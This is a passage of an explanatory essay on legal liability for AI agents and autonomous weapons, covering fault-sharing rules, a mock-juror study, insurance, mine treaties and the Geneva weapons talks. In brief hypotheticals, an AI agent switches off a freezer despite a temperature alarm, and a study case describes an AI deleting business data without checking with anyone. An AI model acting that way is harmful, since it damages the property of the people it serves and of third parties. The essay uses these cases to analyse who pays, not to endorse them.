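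Other critics think existing law is too uncertain to influence companies much. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do. Senator Andy Kim argued at the hearing that companies' voluntary commitments would not be enough.

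The critics have the better case, at least about existing law. Creators are not generally liable for whatever they build. A victim has to find a tort that fits, usually prove fault or a defect, and have suffered a kind of loss that the law covers. Bessent's statement describes Trahan's draft better than it describes the law he wants to rely on. Courts may eventually fill the gaps, but only in cases that people bring, and many of those settle before a judge rules.

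### When the deployer cannot pay

Suppose a small energy company runs an agent that controls the heating and cooling in a warehouse. The building's manager tells the agent to cut the electricity bill over the weekend, and it switches off a freezer, ruining $1 million worth of a tenant's tuna. The energy company goes bankrupt before the jury reaches a verdict. The jury finds the model's developer 60% at fault because the model ignored a temperature alarm. It finds the energy company, the deployer, 30% at fault for giving the agent control of the freezer, and the manager, who was the user, 10% at fault for her vague instruction.

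Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The tenant gets $600,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the manager, and loses the remaining $300,000.

Under joint and several liability, the tenant can demand the full $1 million from any defendant, who can then ask the others for their shares. If the developer pays, it can recover $100,000 from the manager but nothing from the bankrupt energy company. Some courts divide the missing share among those who can pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a California case in which the court divided it in proportion to fault, so defendants who were 10% and 40% to blame bore 20% and 80% of the loss. By the same method, the developer would bear six-sevenths of the energy company's $300,000 and the manager one-seventh.

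| Rule | Developer pays | Manager pays | Tenant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $600,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, with the developer left to cover the gap | $900,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Joint and several, with the gap divided by fault | $857,143 | $142,857 | Nothing |

Joint and several liability can be harsh on a minor wrongdoer. If the tenant claimed the full amount from the manager and no court divided the shortfall, the manager could recover $600,000 from the developer but would still lose $400,000, four times her share. Proportionate liability avoids this by leaving the shortfall with the tenant, who did nothing wrong. The developer at least had some choice about whom it supplied, and could have asked whether the energy company was insured.

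English law generally makes defendants jointly and severally liable when they cause the same indivisible damage. Many American states have restricted this rule, often by applying it only to defendants above a certain share of fault. With a 51% threshold, the tenant could recover everything from the developer, while the manager would owe no more than $100,000. That seems the fairest result here, but it depends heavily on the jury's percentages. If the jury had found the developer and the energy company each 45% at fault, nobody would have reached the threshold and the tenant would have received only $550,000.

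Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault proportionately between developers and deployers in certain discrimination claims, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

The developer can also shift blame to an absent deployer. Many states let a jury assign fault to someone who is not in court, and under proportionate liability, each percentage point of fault assigned to the bankrupt energy company saves the developer $10,000. California's AB 316 bars the developer from using the AI's autonomy as a defense, but the developer can still blame the energy company.

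### Where mock jurors put the blame

Jurors may want to blame the agent itself, which the law does not allow. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant judged two of four invented cases about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

The participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They were then told that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and divided it again among the other three. In the last round they learned a rule about compensation, and a calculator showed how their percentages would affect what each party paid or received.

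Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the relevant checks, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. One assigned the AI 65% of the fault in the deletion case because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

Three participants began with the same division in the manuscript case but did different things with the AI's 15%:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
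|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved all the AI's fault to the deployer. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the deployer's share, even though the deployer could no longer split the blame with its own AI. On a $100,000 loss, that change would cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000 in a state that deducts the victim's share of fault.

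Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) shifted some of the AI's fault to the victim, the user or both, rather than to the deployer. That figure includes the second participant's answer as a shift, which is debatable. A stricter measure, which counts only increases beyond simple scaling, gives 26 out of 95 (27%).

These are small numbers, and the participants read short descriptions without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. At least some of the victims had also made mistakes. In the kidnapping case, a man was fooled by a cloned voice and did not check the story. Jurors might find it harder to shift blame onto someone like the warehouse tenant.

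Nguyen and colleagues also treated the developer and deployer as a single party, reasoning that both are likely to be corporations, which can agree by contract on who bears the risk. That may be true of two large companies, but a firm the size of PocketOS has little power to negotiate with its suppliers.

When participants saw the financial consequences, they seldom responded by moving a party across a threshold that would change who paid. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They expect this to protect victims without leading many jurors to adjust the percentages to avoid the rule.

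Employment law offers another solution. When an employer is vicariously liable, American courts add the employee's share of fault to the employer's. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The combined 64% was over the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became liable for the whole loss. A legislature could likewise add an agent's share to the deployer's. This would stop jurors from shifting the agent's blame to the victim, but it would not help the warehouse tenant, because it would put more of the loss on a bankrupt company.

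### Insurance and finding the deployer

Compulsory insurance would make it more likely that a deployer could pay. Britain already requires it for drivers, and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 extends it to self-driving vehicles. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim without waiting for the companies involved to settle who was responsible. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the responsible party, such as the manufacturer. In the freezer example, the energy company's insurer would pay for the tuna and then pursue the developer for its share.

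Insurers would have to be willing to sell such policies. Agents are harder to insure than cars because one faulty update could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas most car accidents are independent. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to develop a robust American market for AI insurance. A legislature could limit the insurance requirement to businesses whose agents control machinery or other people's money.

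Some deployers have money but nobody knows who they are. If the agent runs in the cloud, the hosting company probably has an account name and payment details. Under *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1973), English courts can order a person mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. In the United States, a claimant can often sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena to the host. Neither method works if the deployer used a false name and a stolen card.

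The EU's new directive gives distributors a stronger reason to keep records. An injured person who cannot identify a responsible company in the EU can ask the distributor that supplied the product to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to companies that host agents, making a host that could not name the deployer pay the deployer's share. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers, and the attorney general to publish a register of those appointed, but it would not require deployers to identify themselves.

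Identity checks are a problem for people with good reasons to use an agent anonymously, such as a woman hiding from a violent former husband. The host could keep her name confidential unless a court ordered its release.

A deployer who downloads a model and runs it on his own computer may leave no account to trace. Drivers who flee after an accident cause the same difficulty. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on insurers, compensates people hurt by untraced or uninsured drivers. A similar fund for agents could charge developers and hosts according to how much people use their systems. It could charge less to companies that verify their customers, since they would object to paying for companies that don't.

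## Mines, booby-traps and autonomous weapons in war

Marvin Katko won damages because the Brineys had no right to shoot a man to protect fruit jars. Soldiers at war have a much wider right to kill. They may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or walking away, because he is a lawful target even when he is not fighting.

The present-owner rule, under which a device may use no more force than its owner could lawfully use in person, forbids less in war than in peacetime, because a soldier may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. But he may not shoot a civilian, or an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and a mine he lays would kill any of them. Some treaties let armed forces use mines within limits that reduce the danger to civilians. The Mine Ban Treaty is closer to the strict version of the present-owner rule, because it bans anti-personnel mines even where the next person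 to arrive would be a lawful target.

### Mines at sea

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, both navies laid mines that broke loose and drifted. Fishing boats and coastal trading ships kept hitting them after the war ended. China's delegates told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese people.

The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII. In the U.S. State Department's published text, Article 1 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. An hour is long enough to delay a ship that is chasing the minelayer, but gives the mines little time to drift into other shipping lanes. By contrast, the Brineys' shotgun had been set for five weeks when Katko opened the bedroom door.

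The Convention also requires a navy that stops watching its mines to tell shipowners and governments where the danger is, as soon as military needs permit. Another article forbids mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, but a navy can easily evade this ban because it can nearly always name a second purpose.

The Convention binds countries at war only if all of them have joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the law of naval mines, finds that the Convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 but has still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

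The duty to warn can apply even to a state that laid no mines. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania liable because Albania must have known about them and had not warned approaching ships. English law similarly holds someone responsible if they take over land and knowingly leave the previous occupier's spring gun in place.

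### Land mines and booby-traps

The main treaty that regulates land mines is Amended Protocol II (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. It also defines a booby-trap as a device meant to kill or injure that works unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. A shotgun wired to a bedroom door fits the definition of a booby-trap well.

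*CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the protocol regulates mines and booby-traps without banning them. An army that lays anti-personnel mines (meant for people, not vehicles) by hand must either put them in a marked area, fenced to keep civilians out and monitored by soldiers, or use mines that destroy themselves. At most 10% of these self-destructing mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

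The option of a fence and guards is much stricter than the rule English judges applied in 1820, when a landowner could defeat the nut-gatherer's claim by showing that the nut-gatherer knew about the guns. Other provisions require armies to give civilians effective advance warning of mines and booby-traps that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. But a civilian who ignores a warning does not become a lawful target, and the law of war has no equivalent of the maxim that a person who accepts a risk cannot complain of the harm.

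The protocol also bans attaching booby-traps to wounded or dead people, graves, medical equipment, food, children's toys and animals, among other things. People approach these without suspicion, often to help. A separate rule bans building explosives into portable objects made to look harmless. Lawyers argued over that rule in September 2024, after Israel detonated thousands of pagers that members of Hezbollah were carrying in Lebanon.

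An army remains responsible for its mines after it leaves. Article 3 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the use of Mines* (1996) makes each party to a conflict responsible for all the mines and booby-traps it employs, and requires that party to clear or maintain them.

### The ban on anti-personnel mines

Many governments thought these limits too weak and negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Its members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must clear mined areas within ten years, although they can ask for more time, and must keep civilians out until the mines are gone.

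The Ottawa Treaty's ban on anti-personnel mines depends on who sets the mine off. A Claymore is a small American mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. If a soldier watches the path and presses a switch, the treaty does not apply, because he can see who is there and decide not to press it. If he connects it to a tripwire, the victim sets it off, so it becomes an anti-personnel mine and the treaty forbids it.

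| Treaty | Warning | Indiscriminate harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII | Tell shipping where unwatched mines are, when military needs permit | No mining of enemy coasts solely to stop merchant ships | Drifting mines must be harmless within an hour |
| Amended Protocol II | Signs and fences, and advance warning where possible | No mines aimed at civilians or likely to cause them excessive harm | Soldiers monitor the area, or the mines destroy themselves |
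| Mine Ban Treaty | A warning does not make a mine lawful | Total ban on mines that a person's presence sets off | Members must clear the mines already in the ground |

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect in February 2026. Under the treaty, Ukraine cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war. It announced a "suspension" instead, and several members objected because the treaty does not provide for one.

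The five governments have a serious argument. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and a small country may be unable to guard a long frontier without mines. The governments can also promise to map and fence minefields on their own land. But an invasion moves the front line, and retreating soldiers may not have time to mark the mines they lay. The *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey by campaigners for the ban, recorded 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of those whose status was known.

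### From mines to autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapon systems choose their own targets once someone has activated them, but governments have argued for years over the definition. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. A group of government experts working under the CCW has provisionally defined them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes weapons whose target parameters a person has set beforehand.

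Some older weapons have features of both mines and autonomous weapons. The American CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was moored deep underwater and detected vessels by sound. Like a mine, it waited for a vessel to come within range, but it could also select and pursue a target. It ignored surface ships, and when it detected a submarine, it released a torpedo that followed the sound.

| | Anti-personnel mine | Autonomous weapon system |
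|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A footstep or a tripwire | Sensor data that match a description of the target |
| Where it strikes | Where somebody laid it | Anywhere in its search area |
| Ability to tell people apart | Almost none | Depends on the software, and needs testing |
| How long it stays dangerous | Often decades | Usually until its fuel or battery runs out |
| How to stop it | Find it and disarm it | Recall it, if there is a working radio link |

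The Mine Ban Treaty still covers a mine with a better sensor. If a munition on the ground explodes when its camera recognises an enemy uniform, a person's presence still sets it off, so it is an anti-personnel mine. A gun on a post that shoots the same person probably is not, because it does not explode, though this distinction is hard to justify to the people at risk from either weapon.

### A drone sent out for six hours

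Suppose a commander launches a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers and destroy the first one it finds within six hours. Hills block the radio signal, so nobody can monitor the drone or call it back.

He has to follow the same rules as anyone else who plans an attack:

- **Distinction.** He may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians.
- **Proportionality.** He may not attack if he expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
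- **Precautions.** He must do everything feasible to check the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

Testing can partly establish whether the drone meets the requirement of distinction. If trials show that it can tell a rocket launcher from a lorry in poor light, the commander has some basis for relying on it. Proportionality is harder to settle in advance. At dusk the commander knows of no civilians near the likely firing positions, but at ten o'clock a launcher parks beside a school where sixty people are sheltering. Although the drone recognises the launcher correctly, it has no information about the people indoors and could not weigh their lives against the military value of destroying the launcher even if it did.

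A pilot who knew about the people would have to call off the attack. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to cancel if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander who has no contact with his drone cannot learn either of these things during the attack. Read literally, the duty to cancel therefore favors commanders who have arranged to know less. The judges in *Ceballos* refused to give the absent owner of a trap gun a similar advantage, and it would be odd for the law of war to give it to a commander.

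He should have to make up for it before launch by limiting the attack so that his judgement at dusk will still hold when the drone fires. The experts' draft takes this approach. It would have states restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself.

Shortening the search reduces the risk to civilians even if the software stays the same. Suppose three civilian lorries cross the valley every hour, and the drone mistakes one lorry in 500 for a launcher. The chance that it attacks a civilian lorry is about 0.6% in a one-hour search, 3.5% in six hours and 13% in 24 hours.

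So a commander can sometimes satisfy the rules hours before a strike. A weapon searching for warships in an empty stretch of ocean is unlikely to encounter anything that would change the commander's assessment. A cruise missile may also fly for an hour or more, but it strikes a place that somebody has already examined. The valley is a much worse case because the drone selects where to strike, and civilians may be nearby when it does.

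### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each target, because the judgement may come earlier, when someone decides what the weapon should look for and where to use it.

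The directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, although some supervised systems that defend ships and bases from incoming attacks are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. The directive does not apply to mines.

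The directive's main weakness is the word "appropriate", which leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgement is enough. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

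The policy will soon apply to more weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The talks in Geneva

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. On 4 September, after three years of work, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a report that covers the definition of these weapons, human judgement and control, and responsibility. But Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript of the United Nations'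 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The CCW's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a set of rules. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold's organisation campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the result. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

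Three positions divide the governments and organisations involved.

**One proposal is to ban some systems and restrict the rest.** The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars, but not a house or a bridge that soldiers happen to be using. A sensor may recognise a tank by its shape, but it has much more trouble determining whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a shepherd or someone about to surrender. The Mine Ban Treaty similarly covers mines designed for people but not those designed for vehicles. One problem is enforcement, because a software update might turn a drone that targets tanks into one that targets people, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside.

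A treaty could regulate how armies use autonomous weapons by requiring human control, testing, and limits on time and area, without forbidding any weapon because of its type of target. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign that also wants prohibitions, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Governments that expect to need these weapons can accept such rules more easily, but the rules depend on vague phrases, such as the draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which two armies could interpret very differently.

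ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for extra restrictions and that autonomous weapons might reduce the harm done in war. Turkey supports human judgement but denied, according to a United Nations transcript, that the experts' text creates new standards or requires constant human control.

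This last position is stronger than its opponents usually admit. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, and a machine does not shoot out of panic or revenge. People do make terrible mistakes, and *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) acknowledges this in its title, although it argues for human judgement. But existing law mostly leaves each government to decide in private whether its own weapon is accurate enough. A landowner who judged his own spring gun had the same conflict of interest, but the people it injured could at least go to court.

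### Who answers for the wrong lorry

Suppose the commander's drone destroys a lorry carrying drainpipes and kills the family inside. The experts' draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the drone but doesn't settle which person should answer for the deaths.

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that often nobody would answer for civilian deaths caused by fully autonomous weapons. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and a commander who deploys such a weapon may not have meant to kill them. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness. Military law also makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to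 prevent or punish. But this applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which a drone cannot do. Vicarious liability for AI agents has the same problem, since the agent has no liability to pass on to the deployer. Human Rights Watch concluded that countries should ban fully autonomous weapons.

Its argument overlooks little and can't be dismissed, but the gap in criminal liability is narrower than it sounds. Launching the drone was the commander's own act. If he knew that families used the road every night and that the drone often confused lorries with launchers, a prosecutor could charge him with an indiscriminate attack without having to show that a subordinate committed a crime. National military law can go further. American soldiers, for example, can face court-martial for neglecting their duties or for manslaughter through culpable negligence.

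People who make mistakes in person often go unpunished too. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members, prosecuted none, and offered $6,000 for each person killed. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintains that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, but the Kunduz case suggests that accountability may be lacking even with such control.

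The commander's state is easier to hold responsible in theory. It answers for what its armed forces do, and must pay compensation if they break the law of war. Albania had to pay Britain £843,947 in the Corfu Channel case. But the family's relatives would usually depend on their own government to bring the claim, because foreign courts normally refuse to hear cases against a state over its army's conduct. There may also be no breach if the commander took every feasible precaution. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not normally violate the law of war, so nobody would owe the relatives compensation for it.

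### The airliner and the Aegis

The relatives might sue the drone's manufacturer instead. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and can control the ship's missiles. Aegis had recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

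Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected both claims. The federal government allows people to sue it for many torts, but not for those arising from "combatant activities" in time of war. The court held that this exception covered undeclared wars, and that it applied whether the crew had chosen the target carefully or foolishly.

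The law contained no such exception for the manufacturers. The court protected them anyway, because it thought that no duty of care is owed to people against whom the armed forces direct force, and that allowing a claim against the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly. Makers of military equipment also have a separate defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). They are not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers that only the maker knew about.

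There are reasons for some immunity. A sailor with seconds to respond to a possible attack should not be thinking about lawsuits, and the government may knowingly order a design that sacrifices safety for speed. Neither reason applies to a manufacturer that skimped on testing and so sold software that confuses lorries with launchers. Under *Koohi*, a claim against that manufacturer would still be very hard to win in an American court.

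In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The families received the money because Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice and the two governments settled. The relatives of a family in a lorry would also need a government willing to pursue their case.

### Paying without proving a crime

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a new category of "war torts" to compensate victims, since war crimes exist to punish people who act wilfully. A state would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone intended them. Victims' relatives would not have to prove what a commander knew.

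Under a rule confined to autonomous weapons, a state might pay for every lorry that a drone wrongly destroys but nothing for the houses that its artillery accidentally hits. Its army would then have a financial reason to use artillery even where the drone would kill fewer people. Strict liability for AI agents can push companies back to human clerks in the same way.

Crootof's later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), avoids this by covering harm to civilians from any weapon. It would also make states pay for harm from lawful attacks, so the relatives would receive help even if the commander had done nothing wrong. Getting states to agree would be difficult because those that fight most would pay most, and two of them have just spent a week in Geneva opposing the use of the word "negotiate". A fund run by a single country for the victims of its own attacks would be less ambitious, but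 it would not require agreement from other states, such as Russia.

### Borders and police

Police officers and border guards in peacetime do not have a soldier's permission to kill enemy soldiers. The United Nations' principles on police use of firearms (1990) allow them to kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The European Convention on Human Rights allows no more force than is "absolutely necessary" for a few purposes, such as defending someone from violence.

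This is much closer to the spring-gun rule than anything in the law of war is. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think that he threatens death or serious injury. A Memphis police officer had shot Edward Garner, a fifteen-year-old burglar, as he climbed a fence to escape with ten dollars and a purse. The officer was fairly sure that the boy was unarmed. The police, like the Brineys, may not shoot a thief merely because he would otherwise get away.

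European judges also examine what happened before a shooting, which matters when the person responsible is absent. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three IRA members after being told that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. None of them had a weapon or a detonator. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told, but by ten votes to nine it found the United Kingdom in breach of the European Convention on Human Rights because of how the authorities planned and controlled the operation. A police force that sent out an armed robot with poor information could lose on the same reasoning, even if the robot worked as designed.

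From the early 1970s East Germany fixed thousands of spring guns called SM-70s to its border fence with West Germany to stop its own citizens from leaving. They sprayed metal fragments along the fence when someone disturbed a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted several former leaders over deaths at the border. Three of them argued before the European Court of Human Rights that East German law had permitted the border regime. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001) the court upheld their convictions, and counted the automatic and indiscriminate effect of the mines and firing devices against them. The three went to prison for what they had arranged at the border, though none of them had been at the fence.

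Modern armed border systems usually have a human operator. Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry gun built for South Korea's border with North Korea, can detect and track a person by itself but is meant to leave the decision to fire to a soldier. The two Koreas have never signed a peace treaty, so the law of war may give that soldier more freedom to shoot than a guard on an ordinary border.

On an ordinary border, most people who climb the fence at night are looking for work or safety, or carrying goods to sell. Even if an automated gun tower correctly identified every one of them as an illegal entrant, that would not justify shooting them, because a human guard in the same place would have no right to shoot them either.
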